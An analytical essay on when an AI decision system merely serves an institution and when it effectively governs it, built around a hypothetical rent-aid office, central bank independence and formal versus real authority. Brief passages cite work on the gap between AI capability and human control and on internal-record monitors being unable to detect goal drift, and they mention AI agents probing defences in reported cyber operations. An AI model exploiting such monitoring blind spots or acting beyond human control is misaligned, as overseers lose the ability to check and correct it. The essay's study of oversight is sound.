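# When an AI System Improves an Institution: Criteria for Telling Optimisation from Control

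## Optimising for an institution and governing it

Public offices, courts, hospitals and firms make many decisions about people under rules that legislators, managers or professional bodies have written. Many now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which rank applications, flag suspected fraud or recommend treatments. Such a system can improve an institution by pursuing a human-chosen goal more accurately or cheaply than the staff did. It can also improve results by taking over some of the choices involved in governing the institution, such as whose need comes first. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, and people who have considered the question disagree about where one ends and the other begins.

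### The housing office

In a hypothetical city, the housing office decides 10,000 applications a year for emergency rent aid, a payment to tenants who are about to lose their homes. Caseworkers read each file and grant or refuse the money, and auditors find that 12% of the decisions are wrong. The office then installs an AI system that reads the files and issues the decisions. The error rate falls to 7%, which means 700 wrong decisions a year instead of 1,200, and some households keep homes they would otherwise have lost.

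This gain is real and should not be dismissed, but much remains unknown, including who chose what counts as an error. Suppose the old 1,200 errors consisted of 600 refusals of eligible tenants and 600 payments to ineligible ones, and the new 700 consist of 650 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful payments. The error rate has fallen by five points, but 50 more eligible tenants are refused aid. A treasurer might call that a success, though a tenants' union would not. Somebody decided that a wrongful refusal should count the same as a wrongful payment, and we can't tell from the 7% whether it was the city council, the office manager or an engineer at the software firm who didn't realise they were making a decision. The error rate also depends on how errors are identified. If the auditors count an error only when an applicant appeals and wins, anything that discourages appeals will lower the rate.

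The figure also does not show who can reject an output. A caseworker may be able to set aside a refusal before the letter goes out, or only a supervisor may be able to do so afterwards, or nobody may. It is also unclear who could remove the system, and how quickly. An office could go back within days if it has kept its caseworkers and its old procedure, but might need years if it has dismissed the caseworkers. Nor is it clear whether applicants can learn the reason for a refusal, correct an error in their recorded income or put their case to a person.

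### Objective, principal, governing, legitimacy

An *objective* is what someone tells a system to achieve, including how to weigh conflicting aims. "Make fewer mistakes" is incomplete as an objective until someone says how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal. The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf a system or an official acts. For the housing office, that is presumably the council, which in turn acts for the city's residents. At each step, whoever is acting may fail to serve their principal.

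*Governing* means settling which rules, options or outcomes bind other people. The word is neutral here. A council governs when it passes an eligibility rule. A caseworker governs a little when she decides that a broken boiler counts as "exceptional hardship" and her decision stands. A clerk who only compares an income with the threshold in the by-law hardly governs at all, because the council has already settled what follows. Governing does not require anyone to give an order. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, separates the means of governing power, such as law, algorithms or a parent's instructions, from its modality, which is how the means works on people, for example by coercing them, nudging them or pre-empting what they would have done. A by-law can forbid late applications and leave an official to refuse them, while an online form that will not open after the deadline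 has the same effect without an official or a refusal.

Whether a body has the right to govern is a separate question. This right is called *legitimacy*, and it is distinct from governing well. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, ask why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Social scientists who follow Max Weber instead use the word for people's belief that their rulers have the right to rule. In that sense, the housing system would become legitimate once enough applicants trusted it, but in the sense used here, their trust would not settle whether it had the right to govern.

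The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a dispute over how far ruling well differs from having the right to rule. For Philip Pettit, a state is just if its social order promotes every citizen's freedom from domination, roughly from being subject to power one cannot check, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can meet either condition without the other. John Simmons argues that states in general may be justified if it is morally better to have them than not, but a particular state has a right to its citizens' obedience only if they have actually consented to it. On his view, showing that some AI system of this kind does better than the housing office's caseworkers would not yet show that this one may bind this city's tenants. John Rawls connects justice and legitimacy more closely, holding that just institutions are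 always legitimate, though legitimate ones may be unjust.

### Two senses of control

"Control" causes more trouble than any of these words, because people use it in two directions. A system has control over outcomes to the extent that its outputs determine what happens, in this case whether the rent gets paid. People have control over the system to the extent that they can steer it, check it and stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this second kind as the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to "understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain, and interrupt" what AI systems do. Their subject is catastrophe, a long way from rent aid, but the bookkeeping carries over. They write the gap between what AI systems can bring about and what people can keep in check as

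G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the systems' consequential capabilities at time t and C_control for people's capacity to contain them. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as they concede, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can compute it. They also warn against reading too much into its movement: a widening gap may leave a safe margin, and a gap that has not changed for years may have been unsafe all along.

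A system's control over outcomes and people's control over the system can therefore rise together. When the housing system starts issuing decisions, its control over outcomes goes from zero to 10,000 cases a year. People's control over it need not fall, since the office could hire more auditors and install a stop button in the same week. Sienicki and Sienicki argue similarly that delegation alone does not disempower a society whose people keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Both kinds of control can also be low. A system that only sorts the morning's files into a queue has modest control over outcomes, yet there may be nobody in the office who understands the sorting or can change it.

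### Why better results cannot settle the matter

Two hypothetical housing offices, one in the east of a country and one in the west, use AI systems that give the same answer on every one of their 10,000 applications. In the east office, the council set the eligibility rules and weights, caseworkers can override any output, and the old procedure is still usable. In the west office, the weights emerged from the system's training without anyone choosing them, no member of staff can override an output, and nobody remembers how to do the job by hand. Both offices report a 7% error rate, and every other statistic an auditor could extract from their decisions would also match, including how much each family received. Measuring results therefore cannot show that the east office's system serves the institution while the west office's system governs it.

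If both councils voted next month to put families with small children first, only the east office's decisions would change. Finding out who governs an office requires knowing how its decisions would respond to changes like this, which a year's error rate does not measure.

Getting the right answer for tenants does not by itself give anyone the right to govern them. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent and only secondarily from skill. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and expertise is a poor candidate because people can reasonably doubt that the supposed expert is one. Estlund's model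 is the jury. A properly conducted verdict binds, within limits, even when it is mistaken, and a jailer who privately believes the prisoner innocent must not unlock the cell. But if trials were no better than a coin toss at finding the guilty, Estlund argues, it would be hard to see why anyone should heed them. Accuracy is therefore part of what gives the procedure its authority, but being the most accurate is not enough to give someone authority.

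Not everyone finds this persuasive. When Estlund raised the "boss" question in an online exchange, the economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea back to Plato, who asked both what the right political decisions are and who should be in charge, and answered the second question by choosing those who know best.

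If Caplan and Plato are right, the error rate is evidence about legitimacy, perhaps strong evidence, but it is still no evidence about whether the system governs. Someone who judges legitimacy by results could consistently say that the west office's system governs its applicants and has every right to.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

The idea of a machine that governs is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. He took the title from the Greek word for a ship's pilot. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that Wiener did not know the physicist Ampère had used the same term in 1834 for the science of government. On 28 December *Le Monde* ran a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar whom Futuribles' *DUBARLE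 Dominique* describes as a religious scholar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic. The headline announced a step towards the "machine à gouverner", the governing machine.

The review, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, gets there gradually. Dubarle lists machines that read aloud to the blind, search libraries, aim anti-aircraft guns and play chess. Another would carry out all the operations of a postal cheque office, and Dubarle sees no reason why a machine should not also manage a bank. He then describes one that gathers information on production and markets, works out from people's average psychology how a situation will probably develop, and identifies the most favourable decision. Dubarle treats government as a game in the mathematical sense of John von Neumann. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game and the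 only coordinator of all the partial decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need to use violence. Dubarle does not identify where, between the cheque office and the planner, administration becomes government.

Dubarle doubted that such a machine was close, because human affairs resemble games whose rules are incomplete and change during play, and the Gallup poll had just miscalled the American presidential election. Predictions would stay stable only if most players were ignorant enough for skilled ones to exploit them, or if they willingly left the decisions to a privileged few. Either way, Dubarle feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" depended on deliberate injustice. This is the housing office's problem on the largest scale, because the aggregate figures are good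 but nobody was entitled to produce them. Dubarle's alarm had faded by September 1950, when, Triclot reports, Dubarle wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers first published in 1950. In the revised edition, Wiener (1954) quotes the review at length and argues that the governing machine is far too crude to seize control of anyone. He thinks the real risk is that one person or a group will use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to tighten their hold on everybody else. Political leaders might also rule without the machine, using techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. For Wiener, bureaus, armies and corporations that use people as cogs are machines too. He also contrasts "know-how",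 the skill of accomplishing a purpose, with "know-what", the judgement of what the purpose should be. For example, an office that has cut its errors from 12% to 7% has shown know-how.

Wiener's answer complicates the second sense of control, because the people who have complete control over a system may be the wrong people. If the housing director can adjust the system at will and the tenants cannot even question it, the director governs the tenants more tightly than before, though the system does not govern them. Lazar similarly argues that a person's relation to a bot is, so far, a relation to whoever designed or deployed it, although generative AI may eventually change that. Wiener's reassurance was also provisional. It depended on machines not yet being able to account for the range of human situations, so it weakens as they improve. Dubarle's worry and Wiener's can also both be true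 of a single system, which may carry out its director's wishes on the matters the director thinks about and settle all the others by itself.

### Where the line might fall

On one view, whoever sets the goal governs, so the housing system remains an instrument as long as the council chooses its objective and the weights within it. On another, the answer depends on who can replace the system or stop its outputs, and on whether those with the recognised right to decide (formal authority) also have effective control over the decision (real authority). Others think the system starts to govern when nobody can remove it without unacceptable harm or expense. A more demanding view is that deciding which options people have is already governing, even if a council set the goal and could switch the system off tomorrow. The results-first view is about who should govern rather than who does. It holds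 that better results give a system the right to decide, even if that leads to what the philosopher John Danaher calls algocracy, public decision-making that algorithms structure or constrain. The difference between optimising for an institution and governing it may be one of degree, since a council may choose some of the weights but not others, reverse a few refusals a month, and be able to replace the system within a year but not within a week.

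## The view that whoever sets the goal governs

On this view, the council still governs even if the housing system reads every file and sends every letter, because the council decided what a good decision is. The economist Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, argues that most quarrels over AI are about what the owners wanted their systems to do, rather than about systems failing to do it. An automated decision makes some people better off at others' expense, so it matters most who picks the objective. Kasy thinks that in practice whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy picks it. Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book on the subject, adds that citizens can judge objectives without technical training, much as they can vote on right of way at a crosswalk without being automotive engineers.

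### The cost of a wrongful refusal

Let w be the cost of paying an ineligible applicant for rent aid and r the cost of refusing an eligible one. The system estimates a probability p that an applicant is eligible. Paying that applicant then costs (1 − p)w on average, and refusing costs pr. The office should pay when refusing would cost more, which means when

p > w/(w + r).

If the council counts both mistakes as equally bad (w = 1, r = 1), the threshold is 0.5. If it counts a wrongful refusal as four times as bad (w = 1, r = 4), the threshold is 0.2. An applicant at 0.35 is refused under the first ratio and gets the rent under the second. Even with a better forecaster, the council would still need the ratio as long as any doubt remained, so whoever picks it makes policy for everyone between 0.2 and 0.5.

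The ratio also changes what counts as an improvement. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 0.35 probability of being eligible. Refusing them all produces about 350 wrongful refusals, and paying them all produces about 650 wrongful payments. A council that counts a wrongful refusal as four times as bad as a wrongful payment (r = 4) would want the office to pay, because that cuts the weighted total of errors from 1,400 to 650, even though the number of errors nearly doubles. An office can therefore do what its council wants and report a worse error rate. The housing office's earlier move from 600 mistakes of each kind to 650 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful payments is a gain unless a wrongful refusal is more than 11 times as bad as a wrongful payment. The treasurer and the tenants' union can debate whether it is without an engineer.

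Institutions sometimes leave the ratio unset without noticing. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that the airline allowed claims for a discounted fare after the trip. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) traces the failure to an objective that nobody had reviewed. The airline had never weighed a confident wrong answer against a refusal to answer, though the chatbot was in effect trading one against the other in every conversation. The airline's responsibility for the result does not mean that anyone there had chosen it.

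### Goal independence and instrument independence

Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI, when they handed control of interest rates to experts whose work few politicians could do. By the early 1990s, economists increasingly agreed that central banks should be independent. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, divided that independence into two kinds. A bank has goal independence if it is free to choose what monetary policy should ultimately achieve, for instance by putting stable output ahead of stable prices. It has instrument independence if it is free to choose the means.

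The Reserve Bank of New Zealand is their example of a bank with independence over its methods but not its goals. Its contract with the government described the goals precisely, including a negotiated path for inflation with allowances for supply shocks, and the bank chose how to meet them. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither kind of independence. The US Federal Reserve had both to a considerable degree, because Congress had given it a vague mandate.

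Debelle and Fischer had two reasons for denying a central bank goal independence. First, in the economic models of the time, the bank minimises a loss function that puts one weight on inflation and another on lost output, just as the housing office puts weights on its two mistakes. Nothing in those models shows what anyone would gain by letting the bank pick its own weights. Their second reason was political. They thought that countries face a real trade-off between deep recessions and variable inflation, and that a bank isolated from politics would care too much about inflation. They pointed to Germany, where the central bank, the Bundesbank, was independent. During the disinflation of the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation, against 1.8% in the United States. They did not say that Germany was wrong to accept this loss,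 but they wanted the people making such decisions to answer to elected representatives.

Their statistical evidence is weaker than their argument. Across 17 industrialised countries, inflation tended to be lower where the law named monetary stability among the bank's goals and where the bank had instrument independence. But in a regression that included both, the estimated effect of the legal goal was 2.28 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.61. A finer measure of banks' legal objectives showed no significant effect. The trade-off between inflation and output, their main reason for worrying about who sets the goal, did not appear in their cross-country regressions.

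The economist Kenneth Rogoff had proposed appointing a central banker known to dislike inflation more than the public does. Debelle and Fischer suggest that such a bank has no goal independence, since its goals are those of the banker the government selected. If so, a principal can set a goal by choosing an agent whose priorities it knows. A council that tested several AI systems, measured how each traded refusals against payments, and bought the one that behaved as if r = 4 would have set the goal, just as if it had written that number into a by-law. The west office's council had not set the goal in either way, since it never chose its system's weights.

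Debelle, by then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, returned to the subject in 2017 in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. He judged that the distinction had held up, and that the political process should set the goal while the bank pursues it as it sees fit and accounts for the results. Later researchers had added 20 years of data and still found lower inflation where banks had instrument independence. Debelle admitted that the favourable verdict rests mostly on assertion, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

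Debelle also described strains on the arrangement. After the 2008 financial crisis, some central banks bought so many assets that the purchases began to resemble government spending policy, and the effect on house and share prices may have redistributed more wealth than ordinary interest rate changes do. Governments had also asked central banks to protect financial stability, which people could define only by pointing to its absence in 2008. It was unclear who should define that goal more precisely, or whether central banks should be free to use any instrument to pursue it.

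### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* that an agency insulated from daily politics should take charge of a goal only if the public broadly agrees on it and politicians would struggle to stick to it themselves. The agency must not have to make big choices about distribution or basic values, and the legislature must set it a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. Tucker's full list, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, adds that an agency with several objectives should have them in strict order, so that it turns to the second only after meeting the first.

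On this account, expertise alone does not justify giving a body the power to decide. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker points out that an expert body could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. Tucker supports insulating officials because they can keep a promise that a politician facing an election would be tempted to break. A fall in the housing system's error rate from 12% to 7% is a gain in expertise, so by itself it supports letting the system advise, and the council would need another reason to let it decide. The council might have such a reason if councillors feared pressure to favour their own wards, because they could bind themselves by publishing a ratio and letting software apply it to everyone.

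Rent aid would do badly on Tucker's other tests. Auditors can monitor both kinds of mistake, but the treasurer and the tenants' union disagree about the purpose, and the ratio between w and r is a distributional choice. Strict ordering does not work either, because if avoiding wrongful refusals always comes first, the office must pay anyone with the slightest chance of being eligible. The council would do better to set a limit, such as refusing no more than 2% of eligible applicants, and have the system minimise wrongful payments within it.

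Failing these tests does not rule out using the system. Tucker designed them for agencies that politicians cannot steer from day to day, but the council could keep control of the ratio and change it at any meeting. The tests show that the council should not set the ratio once and never review it.

Many human agencies fail them too. Tucker notes that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority must protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition, but has no weights for trading one goal against another. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar list, and Tucker reports that a newly appointed chair planned to shift the emphasis towards helping firms raise capital. If whoever sets the goal governs, that chair was governing, and so is anyone else who sets such weights. Tucker accepts that no neat line separates politics from administration and that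 only politics can decide what counts as political.

Monitoring also takes some competence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, evaluate a central bank governor's testimony and appoint someone else. If a system were far more capable than its overseers, it might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still captured what people cared about. The council would keep the right to set r but could no longer check whether the system was applying it as the council intended.

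### Lessons from administrative law

American law has a version of this view. Congress may give an agency rule-making power only if it also provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that machine learning passes this test easily, because algorithms do not set their own objective functions. Courts have accepted instructions as loose as acting in the public interest, so a precise mathematical objective ought to be acceptable too. They compare an algorithm to the thermometers that food safety officials use to decide how to store fish. In The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, they add that the basic terms of the objective will always be open to disclosure. If they are right, the tenants' union could at least find out what r is.

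However, even a precise objective can come from a contractor. Coglianese and Lehr suggest in a footnote that courts might look harder at a system if only low-level staff had specified its objective. This point deserves more attention, since their argument depends on authorised officials specifying the objective. The division of labour has also become less clear since they wrote. As Kasy explains, developers train large language models to predict text and then to produce answers that human raters like. A council that instructs such a model to assess rent applications adds its own objective to one the developer has already chosen.

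Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks when people may hand the governance of AI to AI systems. Legislatures have long had to delegate to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose, and Caputo thinks administrative law shows that the problem is manageable. In Caputo's view, people should delegate for specific and limited purposes, under something like an intelligible principle. They should keep the gravest matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, for themselves, or at least give the AI detailed instructions and oversee it closely. Caputo models this on the American "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must be extremely explicit before an agency may decide a question of great importance.

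Caputo also argues that good procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A court that cannot judge an agency's technical conclusion can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Public comment brings in local knowledge and adds legitimacy. Relying on superior competence is sometimes right, because a Congress that tried to do all its agencies' work would stop functioning as a legislature.

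In one of Caputo's applications, an AI system works out the thresholds at which a developer must run comprehensive safety evaluations, and an accountable person accepts or rejects them. This is slightly at odds with the advice to keep critical risk thresholds in human hands. The housing formula suggests a way to reconcile the two. If a system acts once a probability passes some threshold t, that threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, r/w = (1 − t)/t. Someone asked to approve a threshold of 0.2 could learn that it treats a missed danger as four times as bad as a false alarm, and decide whether that seems right. Without the conversion, they might not notice the value judgement in the number. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary.

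### Gaps in the objective

This view assumes that people can fully specify an objective, but they rarely do. In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Rohde (2026) argues that human goals are never complete. People who ask for efficiency also want fairness, but they don't say so because they expect other people to understand. A system that pursues only the stated goal will sacrifice the unstated ones, so Rohde worries more about "over-obedience" than about disobedience.

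Suppose the council has set w = 1 and r = 4. In November the fund can pay for one more household, and two applicants remain. One is at 0.6 and has two months' notice from the landlord, while the other is at 0.4 and faces eviction on Friday. Both are above the threshold, but the ratio favours the applicant at 0.6, because refusing that applicant would do more harm on average. The ratio doesn't account for how soon each household would lose its home, and the council never said whether it should. A wrongful refusal is also probably not four times as bad for every household. The council might have said nine times for families with small children, which would lower their threshold to 0.1. Whatever the system does in such cases, it applies a weight that the council never considered.

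Central banks have filled gaps like these themselves. German law required the Bundesbank to protect the currency, and to support the government's economic programme when doing so did not conflict with that goal. Debelle and Fischer credit the bank with defining a clearer mandate for itself. Money and Banking describes the Federal Reserve as having publicly interpreted its several unranked goals, which makes its choices easier to monitor. Both banks were setting part of their own goals, though most people would call this good administration.

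Li and colleagues narrow the problem by distinguishing between clarifying an existing intention, which only supplies information, and establishing or revising a goal, which requires the principal's authority. If the by-law says "household income" and an applicant's lodger moved out yesterday, the minutes of the council's debate may show what the councillors meant, and an AI system might be very good at finding it. But the minutes won't show what the councillors thought about the last household in November, because they never considered that case. The boundary is blurry, since councillors often discover what they meant only when they see a case. Lawyers have similar trouble distinguishing between applying a rule and exercising judgement.

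The objection therefore shows that a system can do more than optimise even when humans set its objective. This matters more when more decisions depend on weights that nobody chose. If 50 out of 10,000 rent applications do, the council still sets nearly all of the policy, but if 5,000 do, the council has stated a goal and left much of the policy unset.

### Choosing the means

Rohde also objects that even when a goal is complete, setting it is a different kind of authority from deciding how to pursue it from moment to moment. A chief executive may set a strategy, but if an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews, Rohde considers the executive's authority nominal. Rohde illustrates this with a set of cyber operations reported in 2025, in which people picked the targets and approved escalation while AI agents decided how to probe the defences and when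 to proceed. The case is an anonymised illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Suppose the council tells the system that handles rent aid to halve wrongful payments without refusing any more eligible tenants. Suppose also that the system could meet this target either by asking all 10,000 applicants for three more documents or by investigating only the self-employed, whose incomes are hard to verify. The document request would put a small burden on everyone, while the investigations would put a heavy one on a few hundred people. Both methods satisfy the objective, so the system chooses between them, and because its choice binds the applicants, the system governs them in this case.

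Defenders of the view can reply that everyone already knew instruments could do harm. A central bank that raises interest rates costs borrowers money, and the government knows this when it gives the bank that power. Debelle says that public servants in many fields work on the same terms, but concedes that larger distributional effects could compromise the legitimacy of instrument independence. Freedom over means matters to the extent that the available means treat people differently. Delegating the choice between two statistical methods that both put an applicant at 0.35 transfers almost no power, whereas delegating the choice between documents and investigations transfers a good deal. The council could take that power back by forbidding one of those two options or by adding applicants' time to the objective, and in that respect the problem is another gap.

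Rohde is right that some authority moves to the system, but "nominal" is too strong. If the council raises r from 1 to 4, outcomes change for every applicant between 0.2 and 0.5, however quickly the system works.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) accepts the transfer and tries to make use of it. It proposes that people hold authority over priorities and acceptable risks while AI agents choose the methods. In science, where grant panels typically judge the problem and the proposed method together, people could name the problems and reward independently validated progress by any method. The paper acknowledges that this might encourage measurable progress at the expense of genuine advances, so letting AI agents choose the methods would be safe only if the measure of progress were good.

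*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when no principal retains authority over its behaviour, even if a person originally supplied its goals, so it would drop the origin of the goal as a test. A car called autonomous is merely delegated, on this definition, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. This exposes a weakness in the simplest form of the goal view. Suppose a council sets r = 4 and its successors, ten years later, want r = 8 but cannot change it. People set the goal, but nobody now in office governs through it. The view is more plausible if it requires that the principal can still revise the goal.

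### Returning questions to the principal

A system that finds a gap could stop and ask. Under Tucker's principles, an agency in an emergency should try to consult key elected representatives before taking a step that is technically within its powers but that legislators never remotely contemplated. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have done so. The housing system could likewise hold the two November applications and ask the council for a rule. One answer would cover later cases of the same kind, so the system should need to ask less often over time.

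Referring questions to the council causes delay. If 5% of the 10,000 applications raise a question, the council receives 500 a year, or more than 40 at each monthly meeting, and a tenant who faces eviction on Friday can't wait for the next meeting. Rent aid is also slow compared with other work that automated systems do. Coglianese and Lehr concede that in high-speed settings officials may be unable to monitor outputs in real time or reject them, and could only modify or disable the system afterwards.

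Li and colleagues give a formula for a related trade-off, the number of steps a system may take between outside checks. Let p now be the probability that it gets each step right, given that the earlier ones were right, and let τ be the required probability that the whole stretch is right. The longest permissible stretch is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the system may take 13 steps. If the principal insists on τ = 0.9, it may take only two, and raising p to 0.99 extends that to ten. Better systems therefore need less frequent checking for mistakes. But the formula measures mistakes against a goal that someone has already set. A more accurate housing system would not necessarily meet fewer questions that the council had never considered, and it might meet more if the council gave it harder cases.

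The system also has to recognise a gap before it can return the gap to the council. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs of a system leave the same internal record, but only one has kept to its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly. The housing system's logs may therefore not show that it has started answering the council's questions for it. Auditors would have to sample the cases that the system did not send back and compare them with what the council decided.

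The council can reduce the delay by deciding in advance what happens while a question is pending. It might tell the office to pay one month's rent and settle the rest later, which treats a month of possibly wrongful payment as less harmful than an eviction. That is again a judgement about w and r, but the council makes it. Some work allows no such interim measure. A bank's fraud system must either release a card payment or block it while the customer stands at the till, and either choice may hurt someone. The bank has to slow the system down or let it settle some questions its managers left open.

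## The view that whoever can override the system governs

On this view, whoever can override the system governs. A council need not foresee every question about rent aid if someone acting for it can reject the answers it would dislike. A caseworker who can stop any refusal before the letter goes out has decided the case even when she lets the refusal stand, because she could have stopped it. The view also allows for gaps in the system's objective. Nobody had told the housing system whether an eviction on Friday outweighs a stronger claim, but a supervisor who compares the two November applications can pay the tenant facing eviction without first writing a rule.

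People have long run institutions this way. Clerks draft orders that judges sign, yet few would say that the clerks run the court. Junior doctors likewise treat patients for whom a consultant is responsible.

However, a person has the last word only if others accept it. In 1951, the economist Herbert Simon defined a boss as having authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does, which workers accept only within some range of actions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, begin from Simon's definition and show that a boss whom everyone obeys may still control very little.

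### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose. The difference comes from information. A principal with formal authority "can always reverse her subordinate's decision", as Aghion and Tirole put it, but she won't want to if the subordinate knows much more than she does and has roughly the same aims.

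Suppose a supervisor in the housing office is responsible for hardship cases, in which the office might pay the arrears, negotiate with the landlord or find the family another flat. Some options would make matters worse, so anyone who doesn't understand a case does nothing rather than guess. The supervisor comes to understand a case with probability E, and the caseworker who prepares it does so with probability e. If she understands it, she picks the option she prefers, whatever he recommends. If only he understands it, she approves his recommendation. Her own choice is worth 100 to her. His is worth 90 on average, because in one case out of ten he prefers an option that is worth nothing to her. If neither understands the case, the payoff is 0. Before subtracting the cost of her time, she can expect

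100E + 90(1 − E)e.

With E = 0.6 and e = 0.5, she decides 60% of the cases, the caseworker in effect decides 20%, and the other 20% get no response. Her expected payoff is 60 + 18 = 78.

The office then gives the caseworker's job to an AI system that understands 95% of the cases. The supervisor has come to rely on it, so she now studies only 10% of the cases. The system in effect decides 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of them, and the expected payoff rises to about 87. She can still overrule any recommendation, so her formal authority has not changed.

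| | Caseworker (E = 0.6, e = 0.5) | AI system, less study (E = 0.1, e = 0.95) | AI system, same study (E = 0.6, e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor decides | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Subordinate decides in effect | 20% | 85.5% | 38% |
| No response | 20% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Outcomes she would have decided differently | 2% | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Expected payoff | 78 | 87 | 94 |

The improvement comes entirely from the families who used to get no response. Among families who do get a response, more than four times as many as before get one the supervisor would not have chosen. An annual report would show the first change, but no one, including the supervisor, would notice the second without studying the files.

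### Why the supervisor stops looking

The better the system becomes, the less reason even a diligent supervisor has to check it. If she studies one more case, she gets 100 instead of the 90e she could expect by leaving it to her subordinate, a gain of 100 − 90e. That gain is 55 with the caseworker and 14.5 with the AI system. If studying an extra case takes time and effort equivalent to 20 points, she should study it when her subordinate is the caseworker and leave it alone when it is the AI system.

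This is awkward for the override view. If the supervisor went on studying 60% of the cases, she would keep most of her real authority and the payoff would rise by seven points to 94, but she would have to do six times as much study. A treasurer could reasonably refuse to fund the extra study. An institution that wants its staff to have real authority may therefore have to pay for that authority for its own sake.

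Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, such as a superior having too many subordinates or too little time. In their model, the superior investigates less thoroughly when a decision is more urgent, and she approves without looking if she trusts the subordinate enough. Both conditions are likely when a system can prepare cases faster than anyone can read them.

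They also find a reason for superiors to hold back on purpose. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less to gain from learning about the case, so e falls as E rises. A firm may benefit from overloading its managers, because overloaded managers can't stifle initiative. This reason mostly does not apply when the subordinate is the housing system, because its accuracy on a file does not depend on whether the supervisor later reads it.

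The incentive problem may also arise among the people. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes a model in which workers invest less in their own judgement once a firm delegates decisions to AI, so the firm may hold back from delegating even where the AI does better. The housing supervisor's E might fall further each year for this reason, apart from any decision about how to spend her time.

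Whether the supervisor can intervene before a decision takes effect or only afterwards also matters. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement where the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the principal may stop the project later at a loss. Suppose that stopping a family's plan once it is under way loses the office 50 points, and that some bad plans lose 20 points if left alone while others lose 100. A sensible supervisor who has studied every file will still reverse only the plans that lose 100. The system then has real authority over all cases in which its mistakes lose fewer points than undoing them would.

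Counting how often the supervisor overrules the system would not measure her authority, since subordinates tend not to propose what they know their superior will reject. If she overrules 1% of recommendations, she may have stopped reading them, or the system may have become very good at recommending what she wants, in which case she governs while hardly ever intervening.

The office could also stop treating the override as all or nothing. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes giving an AI recommendation a weight α between 0 and 1 and giving the rest to an independently validated procedure:

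executed decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

If the system recommends $1,200 in aid, the office's old formula gives $800 and α is 0.25, the tenant receives $900. The organisation resets α as it gets evidence about the system's reliability, and does not treat the system's stated confidence as a reason to trust it. In simulations, Dixon's method did better overall than five simpler rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a rule that simply moved decisions towards the reference procedure did better when the AI was persistently poor.

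This would give the office an option between accepting the system and rejecting it, and it would keep the old formula in use. But the office can't partly refuse a tenant, so for yes-or-no decisions α would have to mean something else, such as the share of cases the system decides. Final authority would also move to whoever chose how α responds to evidence. If that person were an engineer whose settings the council never discussed, the council would be no better off than when an engineer chose how heavily to weigh a wrongful refusal.

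### Meaningful human control

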